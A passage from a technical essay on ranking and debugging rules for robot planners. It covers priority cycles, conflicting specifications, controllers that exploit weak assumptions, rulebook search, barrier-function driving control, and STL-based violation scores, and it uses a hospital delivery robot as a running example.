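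All three priorities have now disappeared. P1 breaks only r1, P2 breaks only r2, and P3 breaks r3 and leaves a door open. With r4 still ranked lowest, these plans are incomparable, and the robot may carry out any of them. The legislators' priority ranks P2 above P1, the manufacturer's ranks P3 above P2, and the council's ranks P1 above P3, so any plan the robot chooses violates one of these priorities.

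To catch this, the designer can store each priority as strict, record who set it, and draw an arrow from the higher rule to the lower. A standard graph search then finds every group of rules in a cycle, in time proportional to the number of rules and arrows. Censi and colleagues define priority refinement to keep strict rankings strict, which excludes any arrow that closes a cycle, but somebody still has to program the check.

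The program should not repair the cycle by deleting an arrow, because the robot's plan depends on which arrow is deleted. If the council withdraws its priority, the robot carries out P3. If the manufacturer withdraws its priority, the robot carries out P2, and if the legislators withdraw theirs, it carries out P1.

### Rules that contradict each other

Don't-disturb rules are always consistent, but most other kinds of rule can contradict each other. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) explains such failures in synthesis, in which a program builds a controller that can respond to every sensor reading. The specification, written in a restricted form of LTL, requires the robot to meet certain guarantees if certain assumptions about the environment hold. If no controller can do this, the specification is either unsatisfiable, meaning the robot fails in every environment, or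 unrealisable, meaning at least one permitted environment can make it fail.

One of their unsatisfiable examples has three rules: start in the kitchen, avoid the kitchen, and always keep the camera on. The camera rule doesn't contribute to the conflict, so a useful report should leave it out. They look for a minimal core, which is a set of rules that no controller can satisfy but that becomes satisfiable if the designer removes any one rule. Here the core is the two kitchen rules.

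A simple way to find a core is to remove the rules one at a time. If the remaining rules are still impossible to satisfy, the program discards the removed rule for good. Otherwise it puts the rule back. Applied to the hospital's plans P1 to P4, with all four rules treated as hard constraints, the procedure goes like this:

1. Without r1, P1 satisfies the other rules, so r1 goes back.
2. Without r2, P2 satisfies the others, so r2 goes back.
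3. Without r3, P4 satisfies the others, so r3 goes back.
4. Without r4, every plan still breaks a rule, so r4 goes.

The core is r1, r2 and r3. In this building, on this day, the robot cannot be on time, stay clear of patients and stay out of the ward all at once. Rankings exist to settle such conflicts, so this one is not yet a fault. Under the original ranking, the robot is late. The designer has reason to worry if the same core appears in every test scene, because the robot will then always break the same rule, or if the ranking doesn't determine which rule to break.

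For synthesis, each removal requires a new check of whether a controller exists. The bound on the time for one check grows with the cube of the number of states. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, which multiplies the bound by eight. Raman and Kress-Gazit also use a quicker method. They write the rules out over a fixed number of time steps as one large formula, then give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Most calls to the solver took less than a millisecond, though in one exceptional case each call took about a minute.

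The quicker method can identify the wrong cause of a conflict if the formula covers too few steps. In another example, the robot starts in the kitchen and has to patrol a distant room, but it is not allowed to use the hall that leads there. With too few steps, the solver identifies only the map as the cause, because the robot could not have reached the room in time even through the hall. It correctly identifies the ban on the hall when the formula covers enough steps. Nobody has an efficient way to find the smallest sufficient number, so most of the examples use 15 steps.

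A specification can also have several minimal cores, and the one the program returns can depend on the order in which it removes rules, so the designer has to run the check again after repairing one conflict.

### Conflicts that depend on the situation

The instructions "follow me" and "avoid the kitchen" conflict once the person enters the kitchen. Raman and Kress-Gazit use this pair to demonstrate a game in which the designer plays the robot and the computer plays the person. The computer moves the person into the kitchen. When the designer tries to follow, the program blocks the move and displays the rule it would break.

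Such conflicts can keep a robot from reaching its goal in two ways. In deadlock, the robot has no permitted move. For example, one rule may require it to stay out of a certain room whenever it senses a person, while another requires it to stay where it is whenever it senses a person. If somebody appears while the robot is in that room, it cannot obey both rules. In livelock, the robot can keep moving but can never reach its goal. The first rule causes this if the only route to the goal leads through that room and the robot always senses a person.

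The designer can rank the rules, write an exception, or add an assumption, for example that the person will eventually leave. An assumption is often the most natural repair because it leaves the rules unchanged. But it makes the robot's obligations conditional, so a controller may meet them by making the assumption false.

Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, give an example with two robots on a grid. The controller has to send the first robot back and forth between two corners, on the assumption that the second will eventually move if the first stays still next to it. From some positions, the first robot can trap the second. The assumption then fails, so the first robot no longer has to patrol.

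They detect this by adding a goal that nothing can achieve. If a controller still exists from some position, it can only succeed by making an assumption false. In the example, they changed the assumption so that it no longer required the second robot to leave the top row. A controller still existed, but it could no longer make the assumption false from any position.

### Valid controllers that abandon the task

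In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in specifications for robot supervisors. A supervisor decides which capability the robot runs next, such as driving or picking something up, and each capability reports whether it completed or failed. They tested coffee-making, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery robot and a quadcopter. Two of these had two versions, making six comparisons.

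The delivery robot has to bring butter and bread to a dining table. If driving could fail forever, no supervisor could guarantee delivery, so the specification needs an assumption about retries. One version assumes that at infinitely many steps, if the robot attempts an action, the action succeeds in the next step. This is too weak because the condition also holds at every step without an attempt. If the robot records each failure before it tries again, every attempt can fail without violating the assumption.

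The natural repair is a "pending" flag that turns on when the robot attempts an action and stays on until the action succeeds. While the flag is on, the assumption requires the action to succeed eventually, even if the robot does other things between attempts. But if the robot stops trying, the action can't succeed and the flag stays on. The assumption is then false, so the supervisor no longer has to meet any of its requirements.

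The synthesis program produced such a supervisor for the delivery robot. It could enter a three-state loop with no exit, in which the robot would keep trying to put items down and never drive anywhere again. The specification was realisable and the supervisor satisfied it, but the robot would have abandoned the delivery.

Conner and colleagues therefore add an audit between synthesis and execution. Their auditor treats the supervisor as a graph and looks for deadlocks, capabilities that run or report out of turn, and loops with no path to the goal. If it confirms a fault, the software doesn't generate an executable program. In the configurations they tested, the work of analyzing the graph grew linearly with the size of the supervisor, but the largest supervisor had only 677 states.

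Another check, run before synthesis, tests whether the robot could make the assumptions false. It can flag a specification whose supervisor turns out to be sound. For example, one coffee-making specification failed the check, but the resulting supervisor was small, worked and passed the audit. A designer needs both the check and the audit, because the check finds a weakness in the specification and the audit shows whether a particular supervisor exploits it.

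They recommend another version of the specification, which makes no assumption about success and counts a failed attempt as progress. Without the pending flag, it was the only version that gave executable supervisors in all six comparisons under both ways of encoding the actions. This is possible because its guarantee is weaker. The supervisor reaches the goal if failures eventually stop, but it may satisfy the specification while failing forever.

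Passing the audit doesn't guarantee success either. The auditor accepts a loop that has a way out, even if the robot might never take it. The quadcopter's goal was to end in either "finished" or "failed", so passing meant only that the supervisor could still reach one of the two. The paper argues convincingly that realisability is not enough, but its own recommended version shows that the designer still has to check which outcomes the goal accepts.

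### Rules that an idle robot can keep

If the designer had left out r3, the hospital robot could satisfy every rule by staying put. The simplest test for this fault is to score the plan in which the robot does nothing. If that plan gets a perfect score, the rules do not require the robot to do any work.

Idleness can be harder to spot. In another example from Ehlers and Raman, a robot must visit a marked area after each request, but a request may arrive only if the robot has just signalled that it is ready. The designer forgot to require the signal, so the robot can avoid all requests and stay idle by never signalling. The hospital would have the same problem if r3 counted lateness from when the robot accepted an order, since the robot could avoid being late by never accepting one.

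They found the omission with two tests. One permanently switches off each of the robot's outputs in turn and checks whether a controller still exists. A controller existed even with the ready signal off, or with any one of the four directions of movement off. The other test counts how many errors in the robot's movements the controller can tolerate. The marked area was one cell away from an obstacle, so they expected the controller to tolerate one error, but it tolerated five. The number fell to one after they added a rule that the robot must keep signalling, so an unexpectedly high tolerance may mean that the specification requires too little of the robot.

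Each of these tests requires many runs of the synthesis program, but the designer can leave them running overnight.

### Missing rules and undefined terms

No program can list the rules a designer forgot, but some results suggest where to look. Ehlers and Raman remove each assumption in turn to see whether it matters. In a workspace with two doors, the assumption that the top door keeps opening was useless to any controller their method would build. Either the designer had forgotten the part of the task that used the door, or the assumption was unnecessary.

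A designer can do the same with ranked rules by deleting each one in turn and running the planner on a set of test scenes. In the hospital table, deleting r4 never changes the choice. Four plans may be too few to test it, or it may rank so low that it almost never matters. The designer should also show the winning plans to nurses and ask what is wrong with them. A nurse would object at once to medicine left unattended outside a patient's door, even if the plan scored zero on every rule.

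People may also interpret a rule differently if its terms are undefined. Suppose the top rule is "do not harm patients". One engineer might count only collisions as harm, while another might also count a missed dose or a fright. The designer can find these disagreements by asking several people to score the same plans separately. If their scores for a plan differ, the hospital has to decide how the rule applies to it before anyone writes the rule as a formula.

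Censi and colleagues suggest learning some parameters, such as how far to stay from an obstacle, from local driving data. They argue that even malicious data cannot compromise safety, because the safety rules stay at the top of the ranking. This is convincing only if the learned parameter belongs to a lower rule. In the hospital, the top rule sets the clearance around people, and a robot that learned this clearance from data on crowded corridors could accept a dangerously small distance.

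### The same ranking with a different score

Two designers can agree on every priority and still build robots that behave differently. Suppose avoiding harm is the top rule, but a robot will hit someone whatever it does. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Plan | People touched | Highest impact speed (m/s) | Speed squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight on | 1 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| Brake and turn | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

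The robot brakes and turns if the score is the squared impact speed, which is proportional to its kinetic energy. If the score is the number of people touched, it goes straight and hits one person four times as fast. The squared speeds for the three people it hits when braking and turning add up to only 0.75, so that choice still has the better speed score.

Checking the ranking cannot reveal this problem, because the ranking is the same in both cases. The designer has to run the planner with each plausible score and collect the scenes in which its choice changes. In this scene, most people would probably prefer three light touches to one hard blow. They might not if the three people were frail patients who could fall, and the score should then include that risk.

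### "Runaround" as a test case

In Asimov's "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium, which they need to survive. The order is casual, and the manufacturer has strengthened the robot's Third Law because the robot is expensive. Near the selenium pool is a danger that could destroy the robot. The robot retreats to protect itself when it gets too close, then turns back to follow the order, and ends up circling the pool.

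The laws are supposed to have a strict ranking, but this is how weights behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger begins 10 km from the pool. If the robot stops at distance d, it scores d for not carrying out the order and (10 − d)² for the danger. A casual order has a weight of 8 and the strengthened Third Law a weight of 1, so the robot minimises:

8d + (10 − d)²

This total is 80 at the edge of the danger and 100 at the pool, with a minimum of 64 at a distance of 6 km. Every point on a circle of that radius has the same total, so the robot can't lower it by leaving the circle. The robot would go all the way to the pool if the order were urgent, with a weight of 20, or if the order were casual and the Third Law had a weight of 0.4.

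Under a strict ranking, the robot would have gone to the pool by the least dangerous route instead of circling it. The order's casual tone and the strengthened Third Law would not have mattered, because the Third Law would only decide between plans that were equal under the Second. If the manufacturer wanted to protect the robot from casual orders, it could rank self-protection above ordinary orders and below urgent ones. The robot would then have stayed out of danger, again without circling.

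A strict ranking might not have gotten the men their selenium, though. Suppose the danger would destroy the robot on its way back. If the Second Law is scored by whether the men get the selenium, going and staying are equally bad, so the Third Law decides and the robot stays safe. If it is scored by the remaining distance to the pool, the robot goes in and is destroyed before it can deliver the selenium.

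The story also contains a gap that no ranking of the laws could close. The robot doesn't know that the men will die without the selenium, so the First Law doesn't affect its behavior until it sees one of them walk into danger. It then stops circling and rescues him.

A designer can test for hidden weights by multiplying all the scores on one rule by ten and running the planner again. This change of units does not affect a strict ranking, so if the plan changes, the planner is trading that rule against another. That is acceptable only if the designer merged the two rules on purpose.

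### Leaving rules unranked

A program can easily list the pairs of rules that have no ranking, but it cannot determine which pairs need one. Censi and colleagues follow the maxim "good specifications specify little" and consider it an advantage that a rulebook leaves open details nobody cares about. A set of 200 rules contains 19,900 pairs, and most will probably never conflict in a way that matters. Engineers who had to rank them all would invent priorities, which others might later mistake for considered decisions.

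The objection is that the robot still acts when r1 and r2 are unranked, and its choice between P1 and P2 may depend on which plan the search happened to find first. The search algorithm then determines the moral choice that the ranking left open.

Conner and colleagues report a harmless example of how this happens. The same coffee-making specification could produce either a four-state supervisor or a five-state one that repeated an action unnecessarily, and both satisfied the specification. Across 40 trials, the result corresponded to the order in which the specification declared its variables, which is irrelevant to the task.

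The two views differ less than they seem to, since Censi and colleagues also do not want engineers to choose the priorities that concern safety. But an unranked pair of rules in a rulebook can mean "either plan is fine" or "we have not decided." The designer therefore has to record which is meant, and who said so, next to each unranked pair that matters in a test scene.

The freedom to choose either plan is useful if the people affected would accept both, as they might with two equally quiet corridors. If one of the plans could injure someone, the hospital should rank the pair before the robot runs, even if the values seem impossible to compare. If it decides to settle such cases by tossing a coin, it has at least made that choice deliberately.

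## Planning when some rule must be broken

Even after the designer has ranked the rules and repaired their faults, the robot will meet situations in which every plan breaks at least one rule. A planner with only hard constraints then returns no plan. A hospital robot may be able to stop and call a nurse, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second even without a plan, and it may break rules that nobody chose to break.

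Halder and colleagues give three reasons why a car may have to break a rule: other road users break the traffic rules, the car's own rules are too strict, or one of its assumptions is wrong. In their design, an ordinary planner first looks for a trajectory that keeps every rule. If it fails, another program may try to repair a trajectory. If no trajectory keeps every rule, a minimum-violation planner takes over. Because this planner's trajectory breaks rules on purpose, Halder and colleagues want a safety operator or an automated verification system to approve it. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

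The four hospital plans are easy to compare, but a planner usually faces far more plans than it can list. One way to find the best is to minimise the score on each rule in turn, starting with the highest-ranked, and to keep each minimum as a hard constraint in later searches. This "preemptive" scheme is exact if each search is exact, but it takes one search per rule, and each search has one more constraint than the last. The table shows four alternatives to this scheme.

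| Method | Plans it searches | Scores it uses | What it finds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted automaton | Endless paths on a finite map | Kept or broken | The path with the highest total reward | Exponential in the length of the rules |
| Rulebook search | Paths on a finite map | Sums along the path | All the best score combinations, or an approximate set | Exponential in the worst case |
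| Rule relaxation | Motions of a vehicle with known dynamics | Amount by which a constraint gives way | The first set of relaxed rules that works | Up to 2ᴺ attempts for N priority classes |
| Packed score | Simulated motions with known dynamics | Levels of violation | The best motion sampled | Thousands of simulations |

### One search for all the LTL rules

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) attaches a reward to each LTL formula. The robot earns the reward if its path satisfies the formula, and the planner looks for the path with the largest total. If n rules have rewards of 2ⁿ⁻¹, …, 4, 2 and 1, the path with the largest total respects a strict ranking of the rules.

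Suppose the long way round is closed and the hospital robot can't stay in the pharmacy. It can go through the corridor, where it crowds patients, or through the ward. Either route takes it to the bedside, where it stays. The robot has three rules: never crowd anyone (worth 4), never enter the ward (worth 2) and eventually reach the bedside (worth 1).

The planner combines the automata for these rules into one that works in rounds. In each round, the combined automaton can enter a layer for each rule, in order, and it collects the rule's reward on entry. It can leave the layer only when that rule's automaton is in an accepting state. Once the robot has broken "never enter the ward", that rule's automaton can never return to an accepting state, so the combined automaton has to skip the ward layer or get stuck there. The planner accepts only paths on which the rounds continue forever.

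| Route | Never crowd | Never enter ward | Reach bedside | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | skipped | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ward | 4 | skipped | 1 | 5 |

The planner then forms the product of this automaton and the map, and searches the product for a path to a loop that contains the highest-earning round. In this example, the robot goes through the ward. The search is sound and complete if the map is finite and the outcome of every move is certain. It takes at most time proportional to |P| log |P|, where |P| is the size of the product, but |P| can grow exponentially with the combined length of the formulas.

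Tůmová and colleagues compare this with running an ordinary search for every subset of the rules, which could take 1,024 searches for ten rules. Their single search can save a lot of work when the rewards are arbitrary. But under a strict ranking, ten ordinary searches are enough, because the planner can go down the list and keep each rule that some path can satisfy together with the rules already kept. The single search also has a smaller advantage for prohibitions. The automaton for "never enter the ward" normally has no next move once the robot is inside, so the planner has to add a dead-end state, which enlarges the product.

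The case study is an imagined military rescue. Three friendly units are captive among seven enemy targets, and the planner commands two drones and a ground vehicle. Each rescue earns 10 points, collecting the units in the right order earns 10, and bringing a vehicle home earns 1. No plan can rescue both the first and second units, and rescuing either means losing at least one vehicle. The planner sacrificed one drone, rescued the first and third units, and earned 32 points, which fits 20 for the rescues, 10 for the order and 2 for the surviving vehicles. All three vehicles are worth 3 points, so saving them can never outweigh a rescue.

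In English, the order rule is not to pick up the third unit before the second. The planner never picked up the second unit and still earned the reward, because the formula only forbids picking up the second unit after the third. Someone reading the English version might have expected this plan to break the rule.

The method's main weakness for safety is that it treats a rule as either kept or broken, so once a robot has entered the ward, leaving does not make the violation count for less. The designer can add rules for particular degrees of violation, such as never staying in the ward for more than ten steps, but each added rule makes the automaton larger.

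### Searching paths under a rulebook

A search that adds up scores along a path can reduce the number of routes it has to examine. Suppose two routes reach the same lift with equal scores on every rule except r2, and the robot has spent 10 seconds in the ward on one route and 25 on the other. Whatever the robot does next adds the same amounts to both, so the planner can discard the second route without examining its continuations. A rulebook search relies on this kind of pruning.

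Pruning can discard the best plan if a rule's score isn't a sum along the path. Suppose r1 is scored by the depth of the deepest intrusion along the path. One route to the lift has a 20 cm intrusion and avoids the ward, while another has a 10 cm intrusion and spends ten seconds in the ward. The planner keeps the second, since r1 outranks r2. If every route onward from the lift involves a 30 cm intrusion, both routes end up with 30 cm on r1, and the discarded route was better because it avoids the ward. To avoid this, the designer could add up the intrusions along the path, but many shallow intrusions could then count for more than one deep one.

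Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues developed a rulebook search called RA\*pex, which can return an approximate set of optimal plans. It extends the most promising partial path first, judging each one by its scores so far plus a lower bound on what the rest of the path will add. The bounds come from Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the path with the lowest total score when there is only one kind of score.

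RA\*pex saves time by grouping similar partial paths that end at the same place. For each group, it stores one representative path and a list of the lowest scores that any path in the group achieves on each rule. It merges two groups only if the new representative is still approximately as good as the new list. It discards a group in either of two cases:

- A complete plan that it has already found is approximately as good as the group's list plus the lower bounds.
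- It has already extended another group from the same place whose list is at least as good under the exact rulebook.

For "approximately as good", the designer gives each rule rⱼ a tolerance εⱼ. Plan x is approximately as good as plan y if:

for every rule rⱼ with rⱼ(x) > (1 + εⱼ) × rⱼ(y), some rule rᵢ that outranks rⱼ has rᵢ(x) < (1 + εᵢ) × rᵢ(y)

Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues prove that for every possible plan, RA\*pex returns some plan that is approximately as good. The proof requires a finite graph, non-negative scores that add up along the path, and consistent lower bounds. When all tolerances are zero, the approximate comparison is the same as the ordinary rulebook comparison.

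This guarantee can leave lower-ranked rules unprotected. Suppose the tolerance is 10% and every route scores at least 1 on r1. Plans x and y both score 1 on r1, but x spends ten minutes in the ward and y spends none. Since 1 is less than 1.1, x counts as approximately as good as y under the definition, however badly it violates r2. This would not happen if y scored zero on r1, because 1.1 × 0 is still 0. When the rules form a single line, the guarantee therefore covers the rules down to the highest one that the robot has to break, but not the ones below it.

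Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues give a similar example, in which their definition treats scores of (1, 1,000,000) and (1.001, 1) as equivalent. They considered a stricter definition, under which an improvement on a higher rule excuses a worse score on a lower rule only if the improvement exceeds the tolerance. They rejected it because their proof requires that if x is approximately as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is approximately as good as z. Suppose r1 outranks r2 and r3, the tolerance is 100%, and x, y and z score (3, 4, 2), (2, 2, 2) and (4, 1, 1). Under the stricter definition, x is approximately as good as y, and y beats z on r1. But x is not approximately as good as z, because its score on r2 is four times z's, and its score of 3 on r1 is not below half of z's 4, so the improvement on r1 is too small to excuse the difference.

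A designer can close the gap by setting the tolerance to zero for every rule that outranks another. RA\*pex would then treat only the lowest-ranked rules approximately, and it would probably lose much of its speed.

RA\*pex also shortens the comparisons. It processes groups in order of their score on a top rule, r1, so any group it has already extended scores no higher on r1 than the current one. If the scores are equal, it only has to compare the other rules. If the earlier group's score is lower, it can also ignore every rule that r1 outranks. These shortcuts made the search up to 17 times faster.

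In the experiments, RA\*pex ran on a MacBook Air with a limit of five minutes per problem. One set of 25 problems used a road map of 321,270 places and 794,830 connections, with one rule ranked above three others. With no tolerance, RA\*pex solved all but the three largest problems. An exact search by Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli did not finish any of them. On the largest random graphs with three rules, the older search took more than a hundred times as long as RA\*pex.

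On random graphs with four rules and a tolerance of 1%, RA\*pex was up to 16 times faster than a version of the older search adapted to use the same tolerance. However, every plan the adapted version returns is optimal under the exact rulebook, while RA\*pex may return plans that are not. RA\*pex took about a minute on the road-map problems that required it to explore up to a million partial paths. This is acceptable for planning a hospital route in advance, but far too slow for a car that has to avoid an obstacle.

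### Relaxing rules while driving

A car's motion is continuous, and a map of places and connections leaves out how fast the car can brake or turn. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* instead uses equations for the car's motion and enforces rules with control barrier functions.

A barrier function b is positive while the vehicle is within a rule's limit and zero at the limit. The controller must not let b fall faster than some multiple of its current value. Suppose the hospital robot must stay at least 1 m from a patient, b is the distance minus 1 m, and b may fall by at most half its value per second. At 3 m from the patient, the robot may approach at 1 m/s. At 1.2 m it may approach at only 0.1 m/s, and at 1 m it must stop approaching. In the paper, the car's controls affect its position only through its acceleration and steering, so the controller applies the same idea to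 several successive rates of change of b.

A second kind of function, a control Lyapunov function, measures how far the car is from the centre of its lane and its desired speed. The controller is designed to reduce this number but can let it grow at a penalty. At each time step, the car's current state is known, so all these conditions are linear in the controls. The controller then finds the controls by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic cost under linear constraints.

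If the quadratic program at any time step has no solution, the controller starts again with some of the rules relaxed. Suppose comfort is in class 1, lane keeping and the speed limit are in class 2, and collision avoidance is in class 3, the most important. The controller first tries to satisfy every rule. It then tries relaxing class 1, then class 2, then both, and relaxes class 3 only if those attempts all fail. It stops at the first attempt that works for the whole trajectory. Three classes give at most eight attempts, and six give at most 64. Each quadratic program usually took less than 0.01 seconds, but a trajectory needs one for every time step.

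Once the ranking has determined which classes of rules the controller may relax, weights determine how it divides the violations among the relaxed rules. The controller squares the amount by which it relaxes each constraint, multiplies the square by a penalty weight, and adds the result to the objective it minimizes. If it relaxes comfort and lane keeping together, it may therefore accept a small extra departure from the lane in exchange for a large enough gain in comfort. The objective also includes the effort of steering and changing speed. The trajectory that minimizes this objective need not have the lowest violation scores.

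In each of the paper's three driving scenarios, the car could not follow every rule, but relaxing the minimum speed was enough to make a plan feasible. In the simplest scenario, the car passed between a parked vehicle and a moving one. The clearance it had to keep from them grew with its own speed, so it slowed down, which violated the minimum speed rule with a score of 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.646 in a busier scenario with two parked vehicles and two pedestrians.

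In another scenario, the car stopped behind a parked vehicle. This satisfied the ranking, but the researchers note that it might not be desirable, so they overrode the ranking by manually relaxing lane keeping and comfort as well. The car then passed the vehicle, with scores of 0.058 on lane keeping and 0.359 on minimum speed. This trajectory is worse under the paper's ranking because lane keeping ranks above minimum speed. A progress rule ranked above lane keeping would have let the controller pass without the manual change.

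The controller can also relax rules unnecessarily. It chooses controls one step at a time, so it may steer into a position where no controls keep every rule, even though different earlier controls would have avoided the conflict. The paper also covers each vehicle with overlapping disks, because the distance between two rectangles doesn't vary smoothly enough for a barrier function. Four disks that cover a car 4 m long and 2 m wide must each have a radius of 1.12 m, which adds 12 cm on each side. The controller will therefore treat a gap with only 10 cm of clearance on each side as too narrow.

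### Packing STL scores into one number

The barrier method in the paper handles only rules that must hold at all times. Signal temporal logic (STL) can also express rules like "reach the bedside within ten minutes" or "return to the lane eventually". Its formulas describe continuous quantities, such as distance and speed, and its temporal operators can have time limits. Each formula has a number called its robustness, which is zero or more if the trajectory satisfies the formula and zero or less if it does not. The standard version works as follows:

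- For a basic statement such as "distance − 1 m ≥ 0", the robustness is the value of the left-hand side.
- "Not φ" reverses the sign of φ's robustness.
- "φ and ψ" takes the smaller of the two values.
- "Always φ" takes the smallest value of φ over the stated time.
- "Eventually φ" takes the largest value of φ over the stated time.

"Until" combines these minimum and maximum operations. The violation score is zero if the robustness is zero or more, and otherwise it is the robustness's absolute value. If the robot passes patients at distances of 1.5 m, 0.8 m and 1.2 m, the basic statement has values of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.2. The robustness of "always stay at least 1 m away" is the lowest of these values, −0.2, so its violation score is 0.2.

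Halder and colleagues object that this score ignores how long a violation lasts. A car that crosses the lane boundary by 1 m and comes back gets the same score as one that stays 1 m outside. Scores based only on a violation's duration ignore its depth. Halder and colleagues therefore add the depth of the violation to a weighted fraction of the planning time it occupies. With a weight of 1 and a ten-second plan, a steady intrusion of 0.2 m would score about 0.3 if it lasted one second and 0.7 if it lasted five. The designer still has to choose this weight, but it affects only the balance between depth and duration within one rule.

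They then divide each rule's scores into levels, with level 0 reserved for a score of exactly zero, and pack the levels into one whole number. The packing uses the same principle as the digit-like weights for reproducing a ranking. Each rule gets its own group of binary digits, with the highest-ranked rule on the left. In their example of a car approaching a broken-down vehicle, collision avoidance has one level above 0, progress has six and lane keeping has three, so the rules need one, three and two binary digits respectively. The packed number is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

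| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Packed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The car that passes and returns gets the lowest number. The planner can now use a single-objective solver, whereas the preemptive scheme would have to solve a difficult problem for every rule. The scores also don't have to add up along a path. Rulebook search has that requirement, which STL scores generally don't meet.

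However, the packed number can have sudden jumps and many local minima, so the planner looks for a low value by sampling:

1. It adds random changes to its current sequence of controls, many times over.
2. It simulates the resulting trajectories and calculates their packed numbers.
3. It averages the changes, giving far more weight to those that led to lower numbers, and uses the result as its new sequence.
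4. It repeats this with smaller random changes and fewer samples, and finally returns the best trajectory it has simulated.

If the weighting depended only on the packed number, at the solver's initial setting in one set of tests, the trajectory with 6 would get 37% of the weight of the one with 5, and the trajectory with 20 would get less than a millionth of the weight of the one with 5.

In theory, the method converges to the best packed number, but only with unlimited samples. In those tests, the solver ran 20 rounds, reducing the samples per round from 400 to 250, for about 6,500 simulations in total.

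Levels also change what counts as best. In the example, the car that gets furthest makes slightly more progress than the one above it in the table, but both are at progress level 1, so the planner chooses the one that strays less from the lane, even though progress outranks lane keeping. Halder and colleagues welcome some of this effect, because an exact ranking puts scores of (3.005, 100) ahead of (3.006, 2), accepting a much worse second score for a tiny improvement in the first. But with coarse levels, the robot can break a higher rule noticeably more than necessary for the sake of a lower one.

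They measured this effect on a simple problem in which a point moves along a line for eight steps and each of eight rules limits its position at one step. The problem is linear, so they could calculate the exact optimum for comparison. In one scenario, each rule had five levels dividing a range of 0 to 10, and the levels led to extra violations averaging 0.9 per rule. The solution broke the second rule more than necessary, which allowed it to satisfy the third. Across 10,000 random scenarios, the average error fell substantially as they increased the total number of levels from 8 to 160.

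### Do these planners break rules too readily?

An engineer might object that a planner that can break rules will do so whenever it is convenient. A hard constraint at least forces the planner to report failure, so someone has to look at the problem.

An exact planner breaks a rule only if every plan that does better on that rule does worse on another rule of equal or higher rank. If any plan keeps every rule, an exact planner returns such a plan, so its freedom to break rules makes no difference in situations where a hard-constraint planner would have succeeded. This answers the objection for exact planners, provided that the ranking and the model are right.

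RA\*pex, an approximate planner, preserves part of the guarantee. Because its tolerances are percentages, the set it returns must contain a plan that scores zero on every rule if one exists. But if the hospital robot has to be slightly late, RA\*pex can return a plan that needlessly leaves every door open. The objection therefore holds for rules ranked below the highest broken one.

Packed scores have a similar limit. A plan that keeps every rule scores 0 and beats all others, if the solver finds it. But when a violation is unavoidable, making it worse within the same level adds no penalty. If one level covers intrusions from 10 to 30 cm and the robot can't avoid an 11 cm intrusion, it may choose a 29 cm one to arrive a minute earlier. The designer can prevent the worst cases by using narrow levels for the rules that protect people.

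Time limits are harder to deal with. An exhaustive search that finds no plan keeping every rule shows that none exists in the model, but a sampling planner may find none because such plans are rare. The robot may then break a rule that it could have kept if the computer had been faster. If one in 10,000 random trajectories passes through a narrow safe gap, a planner that draws 6,500 independent samples will miss the gap 52% of the time. The real solver concentrates its later samples around its better ones, which can lead it toward the gap or away from it.

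The same problem affects the chain of planners that Halder and colleagues propose. If the ordinary planner runs out of time, the minimum-violation planner takes over even though no one has shown that a violation is necessary. An operator who approves the result can see which rules it breaks, but not whether a better trajectory existed. The planner should therefore report whether it finished its search or ran out of time.

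The planner can also check its top rule with little computation if the map is finite and scores add up. Dijkstra's algorithm gives the lowest score that any route can achieve on r1, and RA\*pex already calculates this. If the chosen plan scores higher and no rule ranks equal to or above r1, the robot is about to break its most important rule more than it has to. It should keep searching if it can safely wait.

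## Choosing when outcomes are uncertain

The planners described so far calculate the outcome of each plan. In a real corridor, a patient may step backwards or a sensor may miss a foot, so the same plan can keep r1 one day and break it the next. The planner then has to compare the plans' chances of breaking each rule. If every plan has some chance of breaking the top rule, a strict ranking can make the planner choose on that chance alone and ignore the lower rules.

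### Strict priority under risk

The argument has three premises:

1. No gain on a lower rule can make up for any loss on r1.
2. A higher chance of breaking r1 is a loss on r1.
3. Every plan has some chance of breaking r1, and two plans almost never have exactly the same chance.

r1 therefore settles almost every comparison. Suppose the hospital robot has a three-in-a-million chance of bumping into someone if it takes the long way round, and a two-in-a-million chance if it stays put, since someone could trip over it. Under the ranking, the robot stays put that day and the next, and the patient goes without medicine to lower the risk by one in a million.

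Moral philosophers discuss this problem for theories that absolutely forbid certain actions, such as killing an innocent person. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, use the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but nobody is certain whether the skier is doing it on purpose. The theory has to specify how likely the skier's innocence must be before the ban applies. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* warns that tiny probabilities of an astronomically good outcome could dominate their decisions.

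A designer who rejects the first premise goes back to weights. The third is true of any robot with real sensors, so a designer who doesn't want weights has to reject the second. If r1 applied only to plans that are certain to break it, it would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is to set a threshold and not count a chance of breaking r1 against a plan when it falls below that threshold.

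Smith and Jackson object that a threshold can permit two actions separately but not together. Suppose it permits shooting a skier whose chance of being innocent is at most 5%. If two skiers each have a 4% chance of being innocent, it permits each shot. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so the threshold forbids shooting both. A robot that makes thousands of trips has the same problem on a larger scale.

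### A risk measure and a threshold for each rule

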